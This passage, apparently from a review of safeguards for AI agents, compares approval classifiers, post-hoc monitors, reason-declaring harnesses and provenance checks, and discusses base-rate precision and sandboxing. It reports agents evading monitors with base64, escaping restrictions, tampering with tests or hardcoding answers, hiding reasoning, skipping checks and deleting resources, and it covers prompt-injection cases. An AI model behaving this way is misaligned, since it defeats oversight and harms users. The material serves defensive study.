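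In one run with the limits stated, Codex still approved 22 of 84 out-of-scope actions. Its reviewer had rated 16 of those low for authorization but only medium for risk. In 15 of the 16, the stated reasons for approval mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small. This is partly by design, because OpenAI built Auto-review to prevent serious harm and a minor unauthorized change may not qualify, though a user who had just ruled out that change might disagree.

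Stating the limits helped the agents even more than the checkers. With the original requests, between 13 and 54 of each product's 128 tasks ended with out-of-scope changes. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, none of them proposed an out-of-scope action. However, the added sentences came from the answer key and were complete and correct. Users may not think of every limit in advance, and Yang and colleagues did not test partial or mistaken limits.

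### Reading the agent's reasoning afterwards

OpenAI also monitors its internal coding agents after they have acted. This monitor reads the whole session, including the reasoning that the agent writes before each step, and OpenAI sends the more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes. The three systems work from quite different evidence:

| | Auto mode's classifier | Auto-review | OpenAI's internal monitor |
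|---|---|---|---|
| When it judges | Before the action | Before the agent leaves the sandbox | After the action |
| User's messages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool calls | Yes, except simple lookups | Relevant ones | Yes |
| Tool results | No | Relevant ones, shortened | Yes |
| Agent's visible messages | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's reasoning | No | No | Yes |

An agent's reasoning can explain an otherwise ambiguous call. For example, an agent might encode a command in base64, which represents any data as plain characters. Programmers sometimes do this to avoid problems with quotation marks, but the monitor has caught agents doing it to get around other monitors. It has also flagged agents that called copies of themselves to escape a restriction, and some that tried to inject instructions into the user's side of the conversation. When OpenAI first described the monitor, it had not found any real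 case of sabotage or scheming.

Anthropic's worry about persuasive explanations also applies to the monitor, but less is at stake in each verdict because a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time without stopping anyone's work, and a person can question the agent's account. However, the monitor cannot prevent an action that has already happened, and it depends on the agent writing down its real reasons. Anthropic therefore regards the two approaches as complementary, since a classifier that ignores reasoning can still block a dangerous action by a model that hides its motives, and a monitor that reads reasoning may detect a bad motive behind an action that looks harmless. Trębacz and colleagues likewise warn that Auto-review is not a defence against a scheming model, which could make its request look innocent or stay inside the sandbox.

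Records of what the user asked for also help in investigating alerts. OpenAI says ordinary security logs show that a program started or a file changed, but not why. When security software reports something odd on an employee's computer, an AI system at OpenAI checks the Codex logs for the original request, the tool calls and the approval decisions. It then passes its analysis to the security team, which decides whether the agent did what it should have, made a harmless mistake or caused a real problem.

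OpenAI later let its monitoring pause a session. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, quotes the company's report on the internal model that prompted this change. The model worked for long periods without supervision and sometimes got around restrictions to finish its task. OpenAI concluded that a monitor has to judge what the steps are working towards as well as each step, because steps that look acceptable individually can together lead to something nobody would have approved.

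## Requiring agents to state a reason for each call

OpenAI's internal monitor relies on whatever reasoning an agent writes. A harness can instead require an explanation for each command and block any command that lacks one. EPISTEME, which Bobadilla and colleagues built at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, does this and then checks part of the explanation against what the command did.

### A declaration with every command

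An ordinary shell tool takes one argument, the command. EPISTEME's shell tool also requires a type and a reason. The reason is free text of at least 20 characters, and the type comes from a fixed list of seven:

| Type | What the agent claims to be doing | Changes it may make |
|---|---|---|
| collect-info | Looking around to understand the project | None |
| test-hypothesis | Running an experiment to test a belief | None |
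| verify | Repeating a known check on finished work | None |
| setup | Preparing the environment | Any |
| change-state | Making a lasting change that is part of the result | Any |
| revert | Undoing an earlier change | Only to files it changed before |
| cleanup | Removing its own temporary files | Only deletions of files it created |

If the type is missing or the reason is too short, the harness returns an error and the agent has to try again. Otherwise, the harness runs the command in a sandbox without network access and compares the workspace files before and after. It records the declaration and the changes side by side in a journal that the agent cannot edit.

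In the paper's example, the agent runs the `sed` command that comments out line 22 of a test file, and declares it as `test-hypothesis`. The harness records a contradiction because the comparison shows that the test file changed. It also records a warning because the command's text contains an editing operation, and a third finding because the tests are on a list of protected files.

The contradiction proves that the declared type was false, but not why the agent made the change. An agent that really wanted to find out what line 22 does would also have changed the file, and the list has no type for an experiment that edits something. A reviewer would still have to read the reason or look for a later `revert`.

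Comparing files avoids the main weakness of rules that check a command's text. A Python script that rewrites the test file leaves the same evidence as `sed`, however the agent wrote it. But the comparison covers only local files, which a refund or an email doesn't change, so a harness for those actions would need some other record of their effects.

### Cheating on impossible tests

Bobadilla and colleagues tested EPISTEME on *ImpossibleBench* (2025), a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. In 103 of the tasks, one test requires a wrong value, and in the other 103, two tests require different values for the same input. An agent that follows the instructions cannot pass and should report the faulty test. An agent can pass only by tampering with the tests or tailoring its code to them, for instance by returning the wrong value only for the input in the faulty test.

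Two open-weight models attempted every task. EPISTEME recorded its findings but did not act on them.

| | Qwen3-235B | Mistral Large 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs | 197 | 203 | 400 |
| Cheating runs | 18 | 31 | 49 |
| Cheated by tampering with the tests | 13 | 3 | 16 |
| Cheated by tailoring the code | 5 | 28 | 33 |
| Cheating disclosed in a stated reason | 14 | 30 | 44 |
| Declared type contradicted by the effects | 1 | 2 | 3 |

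The journal exposed 44 of the 49 cheating runs (90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 78% to 96%), in every case through the agent's own stated reason. One agent wrote that it would insert a "hardcoded lookup table of expected values to pass the unit tests". Two people judged the reasons without knowing which model had written them and agreed on 46 of the 49 before discussing the rest.

The mechanical check found contradictions in 3 runs, but the agents' stated reasons had disclosed the cheating in those runs too, so the check exposed nothing new. The 90% therefore measures how candid these two models were and provides very little evidence about the value of comparing declarations with effects.

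The check had few chances to work because agents mostly changed files with editing tools instead of shell commands. EPISTEME requires a reason when an agent uses those tools, but not a type. It assigns `change-state` to every edit itself, so the agent makes no claim about the type for the check to contradict. Of the 2,126 calls with a file-changing type, 1,989 (94%) went through the editing tools, as did all 33 cases of tailored code.

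Bobadilla and colleagues point out that the harness could require a type for edits too. That would help with an agent that describes an edit as an experiment, but probably not with most of the cheating in this test. Replacing a formula with a lookup table is a lasting change that is part of the result, so an agent could truthfully declare it as `change-state`. The seven types describe the kind of action a call performs, and a legitimate fix can have the same type as a cheat.

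In the 5 cheating runs that escaped detection, the reasons were vague or incomplete. Three agents edited a test and described only the problem, as in "The test expecting 0 is incorrect." A rule that flags any change to a test file, like EPISTEME's list of protected files, can catch such edits without a stated reason. Stated reasons were more useful for the tailored code, where the agent was editing a file it was supposed to edit. Without them, a reviewer would have had to read the code closely to notice the trick.

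Bobadilla and colleagues did not run the same agents without the requirement, so it is unclear how much of this candor it produced. The agents' ordinary messages might have disclosed just as much. The experiment also measured only recall. The two raters read the reasons for calls that the researchers had already identified as cheating, whereas a reviewer starting from scratch would have had to find those calls among 6,998. The paper does not report how often the checker flagged the 351 runs without cheating. For example, a test run that leaves a log file behind could contradict a declaration of `verify`, unless the checker ignores such files.

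### Tracing a call back to the request

EPISTEME compares what the agent declared with what happened, but both can differ from what the user wanted. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes ProvenanceGuard, which looks for evidence of the user's intent instead. Before a call runs, ProvenanceGuard checks whether the user's request, the tool's documentation and earlier results support the call. In the paper, "misalignment" means that the agent honestly misunderstands the user, not that it has aims of its own.

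Suppose a user asks an agent to request $30 from Daniel. ProvenanceGuard checks three things in order and blocks the call at the first failure:

1. **The tool.** It has to suit a step of the task. A tool that sends money to Daniel does not.
2. **The parameters.** Each value has to follow from the evidence. A request for $300 fails, but the value need not appear word for word. If the user owes two months' rent at $850 a month, $1,700 passes.
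3. **The interpretation.** The evidence has to support only one action. If Daniel asks for money and the user says "handle it", the agent could either pay or decline, so it should ask.

For a call with parameters a, the central part of the second condition is

∀(p, v) ∈ a: ∃e ∈ E(q, h) such that v can be derived from e

where p is a parameter, v is its value, and E(q, h) is the evidence in the user's request q and the history h of earlier calls and results. The third condition is that no different call also passes the first two.

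The third condition applies to "clean up old branches". That request could mean deleting the local copies or deleting the branches from the server, so ProvenanceGuard should block either action until the user has chosen. A language model makes this judgment without seeing the agent's proposed call, because it might otherwise find a justification for that call.

She and colleagues compared ProvenanceGuard with two simpler methods. One asked a model directly whether a call was misaligned, and the other put all three conditions into a single prompt. They used two sets of runs. Those from Agent-SafetyBench mostly involved requests with missing information, and those from WorkBench came with a list of the correct actions. The figures are averages over 11 models:

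| | Direct question | Three conditions, one prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned runs missed, Agent-SafetyBench (148 runs) | 44.3% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
| Misaligned runs missed, WorkBench (62 runs) | 32.4% | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| Aligned runs interrupted, Agent-SafetyBench (34 runs) | 10.9% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Successful runs interrupted, WorkBench (326 runs) | 31.2% | 36.8% | 13.0% |

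Spelling out the conditions accounted for much of the drop in misses, and splitting them into stages reduced interruptions on WorkBench. Misses and interruptions both fell on WorkBench, so the method was not simply stricter. With GPT-5 as the judge, however, misses on WorkBench rose from 2.3% to 7.4%, while interruptions fell from 45.2% to 13.2%.

The effect on acceptable actions in Agent-SafetyBench is uncertain. Interruptions rose for 8 of the 11 models, but none of the increases was statistically significant, and with only 34 aligned runs a real increase would be easy to miss. About one in seven aligned runs was interrupted, which may be tolerable if the interruption is a useful question. The checks took an average of 2.9 seconds per case with a fast Gemini model and 7.5 seconds with a small model on the researchers' own hardware.

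ProvenanceGuard still relies partly on the agent's own account. To save time and prevent disagreements, it takes the current step of the task from the agent's plan and checks whether the tool suits that step. She and colleagues acknowledge that a call can fit a plan that has departed from the request. For example, if the plan wrongly calls for sending Daniel $30, the payment tool still suits that step. Neither benchmark included plans, so GPT-5 reconstructed them from the runs, and its reconstructions may have been tidier or less accurate than real plans.

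A value can also have evidence in the history without the agent having permission to use it. In the payment attack from *ToolFence*, the attacker's account number appears in a message the agent has read, so it would count as evidence. The third stage might detect that two recipients were possible, but She and colleagues tested only harmless settings without planted instructions. Their method also skips text the agent writes, such as the body of an email.

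### A definition of faithful execution

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, argue that designers of such defences lack a shared definition of success. They compare an agent to a compiler, which translates a program into instructions that a machine can run. A correct compiler preserves the program's meaning. An agent, they argue, should likewise preserve the user's intent while turning a request into tool calls, even under attack. They call this intent-to-execution integrity and define it as four properties that must all hold:

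| Property | What it requires | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction integrity | Each action stems from an authenticated user's instruction | The agent obeys an order planted in an email it was asked to summarise |
| Data flow integrity | Sensitive data goes only to permitted destinations | A bug report to a teammate includes passwords from a settings file |
| Judgment integrity | Irrelevant text does not sway the agent's decisions | A paper that praises itself gets a better review |
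| Tool integrity | Tools do only what they declare | An image generator secretly copies the user's login keys |

Judgment integrity has the most precise definition. Let J(q, d) be the agent's decision on a request q after reading some data d, and let δ be added text that should make no difference to the right answer. The property requires

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

for every such δ, where ⊕ means adding the text to the data. Self-praise in a paper does not improve its findings, so it should not change the review. Qu and colleagues consider this the hardest property to enforce, because an agent cannot review a paper without reading it.

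They argue that the four properties are sufficient because an attacker can interfere only with the agent's reasoning, its construction of a call or the tool that carries out the call. None of the 11 defences they assessed guaranteed all four. The strongest, CaMeL, guaranteed two. It derives the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone, so planted text cannot redirect the agent. For the same reason, the agent struggles with tasks where the next step depends on what it reads.

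EPISTEME addresses a different part of the chain, tool integrity. Its file comparison could reveal a tool that secretly edits the project during a supposedly read-only command. It would not detect a tool that only reads a secret, since no file changes, and it cannot trace an action back to the user.

The definition works better for attacks than for misunderstandings. When the agent deleted the remote branches, it was acting on the user's instruction, no hostile text had influenced it, and Git did what its documentation describes. The deletion arguably satisfied all four properties, yet the user may not have wanted it. The comparison with compilers fails here because the instruction "clean up old branches" lacks the fixed meaning that a programming language gives a program. The definition also allows harmful purposes, since an agent that sends phishing emails for a fraudster as instructed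 preserves the user's intent.

### How far to trust a stated reason

The agents in the EPISTEME experiment had little to gain from hiding their cheating, since the harness took no action on what they wrote. Other evidence on self-reports is less encouraging. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, reports that every model it examined tried to cheat at least some of the time in its cybersecurity evaluations. When asked about it, the models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not discuss the cheating either.

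These findings are compatible with the 90% disclosure rate. Bobadilla and colleagues asked for a reason before each call, and counted a cheat as disclosed if the reason described it, even if the agent presented it as an ordinary fix. AISI asked for an admission afterwards. A model that treats a lookup table as acceptable might describe it frankly and still deny having cheated. AISI found that models often described their cheating as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. Asking an agent what a command is for may therefore reveal more than asking whether it has done anything wrong.

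Reasons can also be incomplete without any attempt to deceive. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of safety in agents' tool calls, cites earlier work in which models used a hint to reach an answer but mentioned it in their written reasoning in fewer than 20% of cases.

Written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring agents. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. A Chinese news article on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), describes the main tests, which found that recent models can solve harder problems without writing down their working and are better at leaving something out of their reasoning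 when told to. AISI has no figures on how often models leave things out without being told to. It still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning to carry out.

OpenAI has also become less optimistic. In March 2026, its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated models' poor control over their reasoning as a safeguard. By November, its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* had concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable, partly because some kinds of training can increase their control over that reasoning.

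A reason written for a harness never had this safeguard. Reasoning is text that a model produces while working something out, and it may reveal things the model would not put in a message. The reason in an EPISTEME declaration is itself a message, and any capable model can make a single sentence sound innocent without a long chain of reasoning. The conditions under which AISI finds monitoring most useful are therefore largely absent.

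The risk is greatest when the stated reason is the main evidence. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail in this situation. Code tailored to a faulty test is a close example, because the agent is allowed to make that kind of edit and only a careful reading of the code would reveal the trick. A false claim that a command is read-only is much easier to refute, because the harness monitors the files directly.

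Developers may be able to train models to be more candid. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes work at OpenAI in which models wrote a confession after each answer and were rewarded for honesty regardless of how well they had done the task. The confessions missed few misbehaviours. Separating the rewards matters because a model penalised for admitting a shortcut has a reason to stop admitting it. A company that used EPISTEME's journals to penalise agents during training could create the same problem.

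### Honest reasons for unauthorized actions

Even a perfectly honest reason describes only what the agent was trying to do. Suppose a user wants an agent to delete the user's own old experiment files from a shared folder, and the agent issues a delete command:

| What the agent declares | What the command deletes | Does the declaration match the effects? | Did the user permit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
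| A deletion | The user's files | Yes | Yes |
| A deletion | A colleague's files as well | Yes | No |
| A read-only search | The user's files | No | Yes |
| A read-only search | A colleague's files as well | No | No |

EPISTEME's checker would report a contradiction in the last two cases, including one where the user got what they wanted. It would find none in the second case, where a colleague lost files. The agent might even have sincerely given the reason "delete the old experiment files as requested".

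Such a reason can still help a reviewer who can compare it with the user's own words. If the agent had written "delete everyone's old experiment files", that reviewer would notice the misunderstanding, possibly before the command ran. But an automated reviewer that reads the agent's explanation may be persuaded by it, so Anthropic hides such explanations from auto mode's classifier. EPISTEME's mechanical check avoids this risk because it uses only the declared type and never interprets the reason.

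Other designs test the call against limits drawn from the request instead of using the agent's reason. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes a certificate that records the kinds of tool, the resources and the number of items a request covers. If a proposed call or its predicted effect exceeds those limits, the system denies it or asks the user to clarify. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) requires separate authority for a call's sensitive values, its exact effect and the decision to make it. In 400 coding episodes, no call passed these checks without that authority, and the agents safely completed 231 of the tasks.

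A model can also be candid about breaking a rule. *Mind the GAP* has a measure for cases where a model's reasoning names the risk of a forbidden tool call and the model makes the call anyway, and AISI observed models that considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. A monitor that rewarded frankness would treat these cases leniently. An agent's warning that a command will delete a user's files can protect them only if somebody reads it in time to stop the command.

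## What the cases share and where agent actions differ from human code

Each of the seven kinds of checker described so far has to judge calls whose form does not settle whether they are acceptable. They differ in the other evidence they get, in whose intent bears on the answer, and in how they usually go wrong:

| Checker | Evidence it gets | Whose intent matters | What counts as misuse | Main kind of error |
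|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors that learn from Java code | Source code | The API designer's and the developer's | Breaking a usage constraint | False alarms on rare but correct code, and many misses |
| Rule-based checkers for cryptography | Code, or values logged while it runs | The developer's | Using a value or call order that the rules forbid | Warnings that are right about the rule but need no fix |
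| Language models that review code | Code with its names and comments, sometimes documentation and data | The developer's | Breaking a constraint, or making a valid call that does the wrong thing | False alarms on correct code |
| Rules and learned patterns for tool calls | Calls, their values and their order | The rule writer's, or the user's if a model writes rules for each task | Breaking a rule, or departing from past runs | Rules looser or stricter than the user wanted |
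| Guardrails tested on permission and harm | The request with evidence of permission, or the whole trace | The user's, the permission giver's and sometimes an attacker's | An unauthorized action or a harmful purpose | Ignoring permission, or reading intent from the wrong party |
| Approval classifiers in coding agents | The user's messages and tool calls, in Codex also some results | The user's | A risky action that the user has not clearly approved | Misses where a vague request passes for consent |
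| Harnesses that require a reason | The call, the stated reason and the changes to files | The agent's, as a clue to what it is doing | A false declaration, or cheating that the reason discloses | Misses where the reason is vague, or honest about something unauthorized |

A detector's errors mostly follow from the evidence it has. The detectors that Amann and colleagues tested had only code to learn from, so they treated rare code as wrong. Approval classifiers see the user's words and typically err by reading too much into them. False alarms are the main error in the rows about code, and misses are the main error in the last two rows. This difference depends partly on how the detectors are tuned, as the two stages of auto mode's classifier showed.

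The API designer appears in the first row because usage constraints also come from someone's intentions. In a talk on API misuse, Sarah Nadi, a software engineering researcher at the University of Alberta, distinguishes what an API's designers intended, what its documentation records and what its users understand. Misuses arise where these differ. Mining detectors are meant to infer the designers' intentions from users' habits, but they often find a common idiom that nobody has to follow. Nadi's group therefore shows the mined patterns to the API's designers, who confirm, edit or reject each one before it becomes a rule.

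A monitor can reuse an API designer's answer for every program that uses the API, but it needs separate permission from each user, and often for each task.

### A written request

An agent's user has usually written down what they want. A monitor therefore has an easier job than a code checker, which has to infer the developer's purpose from a method name or without any clue. Even a vague request like "clean up old branches" gives an agent no reason to send files to a stranger.

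The advantage shrinks as requests get vaguer. Datadog's *profiling coding agents via tool calls*, the abstract of a company talk, describes 656 runs in which the number, order and variety of an agent's tool calls exposed misbehaviour with 100% precision on well-defined tasks. On vague tasks the method failed, and about 30% of the misaligned runs looked normal until someone compared their outputs. An abstract of a vendor's own tests is weak evidence, but the pattern is plausible because there are fewer reasonable ways to do a precise task, so departures are easier to spot.

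*CONTRA* (2026), a study of how the configuration of personal agents can lead to harm, found that agents occasionally took incomplete or ambiguous instructions to extremes, with some deleting files or messages in bulk without asking what the user meant. Harmful actions were also more likely in runs that began with an automatic "heartbeat" instead of a user message, because the agents tended not to ask the user for confirmation. In such runs, a monitor may have only old standing instructions to compare the agent's calls with.

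A user's request also states a goal and lets the agent choose how to reach it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that must prepare a report from approved records. It can process the records on the user's machine or send them to a hosted service, which discloses them to another company. The user asked for the report and may never have thought about the disclosure. In ordinary code, the developer has already chosen the method, and a reviewer can read it.

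### Actions that take effect at once

A warning about code can still be useful weeks after the developer wrote it, as long as it comes before the release. To prevent harm from an agent's email, a monitor has to flag it before the agent sends it. The monitor therefore has to judge each call without seeing the rest of the run, whereas a static checker can examine the whole program. Seeing the actual values in each call helps the monitor, but on balance the time pressure makes its task harder.

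Predicting a dangerous action would give a detector more time. In *Agents can do destructive actions unprompted*, security researchers at Zenity Labs looked for warning signs in a model's internal activity. In all three setups they tried, the detector could predict an action only on data similar to its training data.

Permission can also lapse after an agent makes a call but before the call takes effect. Zhou and Zhang mention a message waiting in a queue while somebody withdraws approval or the recipient's contact details change. A monitor that checked the call when the agent made it would have correctly allowed it, but the message would still go out without permission.

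Some harm is repairable. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), people watched pairs of agents try to clean up after a harmful action, such as sending a spam email, and chose the better attempt. An agent can apologize for the spam, but the recipients have still received it. A change to a file under version control is much easier to undo. When nobody can reverse a call, c is higher in the earlier calculation, where it measures how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. This justifies more blocking, but only for those calls.

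### Text written by attackers

Comments and names in code may be wrong, but developers seldom write them to mislead a checker. An agent, however, reads emails, web pages and files that anyone could have written, and all of it ends up in the same trace as the user's request. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) points out that it is therefore often unclear whether a request comes from the user, a third party, another agent or a file from an untrusted source.

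An attacker may not need to pose as the user. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested requests that appeared in an agent's stored memory with a reason but no claim of authority. All ten model services tested carried them out.

More context nearly always helps a code checker if the model can use it, but it can expose a monitor to the attacker's words. *HARDE* (2026) describes a case in which reading those words helped. A user had asked an agent to synchronise a code repository, and an instruction planted in one of its files led the agent to propose inviting an outside collaborator. The invitation was an ordinary call, but the monitor read the whole trace and found that the idea came from the file. It blocked the call and explained why to the agent, which then finished the user's task. Auto mode's classifier, which never reads such files, might also have blocked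 the invitation because the user had not asked for one. But the monitors that Pramod and colleagues told to rate the intention of the whole conversation could hardly distinguish successful injections from failed ones, so the benefit depends on what the monitor does with the extra text.

Hostile text can also defeat checkers that use fixed rules. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) examines a rule that accepts a payee if the name appeared earlier in the trace as a sender or recipient. Hostile text can put a name there, which corrupts the monitor's record without fooling any language model. The paper's remedy is to accept a value only if it came from a lookup the agent made. This stopped the attacks tested in the paper, but it would not stop an attacker who controls the lookup tool.

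### Agents that try again

Developers can fix the problem behind a warning, dispute the warning or leave it for later. When an agent's tool call is refused, the agent receives the refusal as another result and continues within seconds. This helps when the agent finds a safer way to do the task, as in the repository example.

An agent that meets an ordinary obstacle can also find a worse way to do its task. Anthropic adapts two further cases from its incident log. One agent met a login error and began searching settings files for other credentials. Another tried to deploy software, failed a preliminary check, and repeated the command with an option that skips the check.

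Persistence changes what a miss rate means. Suppose an agent keeps pursuing something the user would not want, by a different route each time, and the classifier misses each attempt with a probability of 17%. Auto mode stops the agent after three blocks in a row. The chance that at least one of three attempts gets through is

1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43%

This assumes that misses are independent. That is probably too pessimistic for similar attempts, because a classifier that recognises one force push will usually recognise the next, but it could be too optimistic if the agent moves towards commands that look more innocent. Either way, a test on single calls doesn't measure how well a monitor detects misuse by an agent that keeps trying.

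### No stable set of correct examples

Mining detectors struggled to learn the rules of Java's iterators from a single project, even though those rules have barely changed in decades. Agents often get new tools, and even when their tools stay the same, the sequence of calls is new for each task. Zhou and Zhang write that an agent's call structure forms during the run, whereas conventional systems fix it in code.

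Normal behaviour also depends on the model. Bobadilla and colleagues found that 54% of Qwen's calls only gathered information, compared with 25% of Mistral's on the same coding tasks. A monitor that learned normal behaviour from one model could therefore flag the other just because the two work differently.

Rules can cover a new tool if they refer to types of tool, such as "anything that sends money", but something then has to assign each tool its type. *Formal Runtime Verification* assigned types using keywords in the tools' names and got 47 of 54 exactly right. The errors were systematic, so a tool with the wrong type would avoid the relevant rule, or trigger the wrong one, every time an agent used it.

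All this favours checking a call against the request, which needs no history of past calls. Learned patterns may still work for an agent that does one narrow job, because its owner can record every run and may collect more examples than most Java projects contain.

### Answers from the agent

Asking developers what their code is for is slow, and Wickert and colleagues received feedback on fewer than half of the reports they sent to open-source projects. A harness can ask an agent about every call and get an answer in seconds, but it is hard to know how far to trust that answer.

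*SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, on tasks where a recorded fact about a person made the final confirmation harmful. When the models were shown the same pages separately and allowed to reason, they said to stop in 90–97% of the harmful tasks and 9–15% of the harmless counterparts. They flagged most of the harms that they had carried out during the tasks. Asking separately is therefore useful because it can bring out a sound judgment that the agent does not act on, but a good answer does not reliably predict good behaviour.

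Shan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Monitoring*, gave agents a side task that the user had not requested. They found that asking the agents questions during the run made them less likely to complete the side task, but the answers did not consistently help a later reviewer identify which agents had one. Questions may be more useful for changing what an agent does next than for finding out what it was trying to do.

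### What happens when misuse is rare

Suppose agents make a million tool calls, of which 100 are dangerous. In its March 2026 tests, auto mode missed 17% of overreaching actions and blocked 0.4% of ordinary calls. At those rates it would catch 83 of the dangerous calls and block about 4,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Its precision would be 83 / 4,083, or about 2%.

In general, if π is the share of calls that are dangerous, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

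precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

When π is tiny, the second term in the denominator swamps the first unless f is tiny as well. The assumed 100 in a million is only a guess, so it is worth varying:

| Dangerous calls per million | Caught | Harmless calls blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 4,000 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 83 | 4,000 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 830 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 8,300 | 3,960 | 68% |
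| 500,000 | 415,000 | 2,000 | 99.5% |

The last row resembles a benchmark in which half the cases are misuse, where the same classifier would look nearly perfect. Pramod and colleagues avoid the F1 score because it depends on how common misuse is in the test.

When people interpret an alarm, they tend to overlook how rare the event is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied the idea to software that detects break-ins on computer networks. Its example is a site with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. A detector that caught both and wrongly flagged one harmless event in 1,000 would raise about 100 false alarms a day, so it too would have a precision of about 2%. To reach 66%, it could wrongly flag only one harmless event in 100,000.

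Even if auto mode caught all 100 dangerous calls, its precision would rise only from 2.0% to 2.4%. For half of its blocks to be correct at its present recall, it would have to block no more than about one in 12,000 harmless calls, which is 1/48 of the published rate.

### Who bears the cost of a false alarm

A person checking each of those 4,083 alarms would go through about 49 for every dangerous call they found. At five minutes an alarm, that is roughly four hours of work per dangerous call, which a company might gladly pay for to save a production database. But people stop checking alarms that are usually false. Axelsson cites studies of operators in power stations and factories, which suggest that most would lose faith in an alarm system well before half its alarms were false. Developers who dismiss every warning about MD5 behave in much the same way.

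*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is too expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. A detector's value therefore depends heavily on how alarms are handled. In auto mode, according to Anthropic, the agent usually only has to retry once after a false alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, this happens about once in 250 calls, and the user doesn't have to do anything. A precision of 2% can be tolerable here because people don't have to read the alarms and so don't learn to ignore them.

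A mistaken block is tolerable only if the agent has another way to do the task. If the user did want a force push and it is blocked, the agent can only ask the user or give up. When nobody is present to ask, Claude Code ends the process once the agent reaches the limit on blocks.

Some monitors also disrupt the agent's work more with each block. AgentWatcher, the monitor of influential text tested in *Influence Is Not Authority*, cancels the agent's pending calls and removes earlier tool results from its context, so the agent has to do more than retry one call. With AgentWatcher on, successful attacks fell from 16% to zero, but the agents' task success rate fell from 60% to 28%.

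Who gets the false alarms also matters. Four thousand mistaken blocks spread over thousands of users are a minor nuisance, but if most of them hit one team's routine deployments, that team has a good reason to switch the monitor off, the reaction Jing and colleagues warn about. Axelsson's argument about network intrusions also applies to agents when alarms go to human reviewers, as the serious cases from OpenAI's internal monitor do.

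### Sandboxes and narrow permissions

All these difficulties come from trying to judge what somebody wanted. One could try to avoid them by limiting what the agent can do. If it has no network access and cannot touch production systems or other people's files, its reasons for running a command matter much less. A sandbox also works the same way whether a harmful command comes from a mistake, a prompt injection or a misaligned model.

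*AgentSpy* (2026) describes a monitor that raises an alert when an agent connects to an unlisted server, makes a destructive change outside its workspace or changes its privileges. None of these rules refers to intent. In tests with malicious instructions hidden in an agent's skill files, the monitor detected 14 of the 18 harmful behaviours that the agent carried out and raised no false alarms in 32 other runs. The tests were small, but the results suggest that many attacks have to cross a boundary that a program can check.

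A sandbox can also improve an intent-aware checker's precision by reducing the number of harmless calls it reviews. In OpenAI's illustration of its own traffic, 93% of actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. If the same share of the million calls needed no review, and all of those calls were harmless, auto mode's rates would give 83 correct blocks and about 280 false ones, for a precision of 23%. This assumes that false alarms are spread evenly across calls inside and outside the sandbox. If they mostly come from calls that leave the sandbox, precision would improve much less.

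The main drawback of sandboxing is that useful work often needs the access a sandbox removes. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Narrow permissions have a similar problem. Zhou and Zhang observe that the agent's plan is often incomplete when the user grants it authority, so the grant has to leave room for exploration and still limit what follows. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) adds that fixed rules require exact specifications. Whoever writes those specifications still has to work out what the user will want, and has to do so in advance.

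A sandbox also doesn't prevent misuse within the files that the agent is supposed to edit. All 49 cheating runs that Bobadilla and colleagues recorded took place in a sandbox without network access. A sandbox doesn't prevent ordinary constraint violations either, and a developer may then release them with the rest of the code.

Other changes stay inside the boundary and look harmless, but can cause harm later. One attack that *AgentSpy* missed added a malicious server to the project's Git settings. The agent sent nothing to that server during the test, so it crossed no boundary, but the setting would still be there the next time somebody pushed code.

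An agent can also do harm with a permission that its job requires. An agent that pays bills needs permission to make payments, and a planted account number can send the user's money to the wrong person. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that destroyed its own mail server to keep a secret for someone other than its owner. It failed to recognise that its owner would lose the use of the server too. A rule confining the agent to its own resources would have allowed this, but a rule against deleting the server would have forbidden it.

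Finally, someone entitled to instruct an agent can use its permissions for a harmful purpose. The permission check in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* blocked the forged instructions and out-of-scope calls it was tested on, but it could not determine whether a request that arrived through a genuine channel was authorized. An agent that sends a company's newsletters needs permission to send bulk email, and a fraudster with a valid account could use the same permission for phishing.
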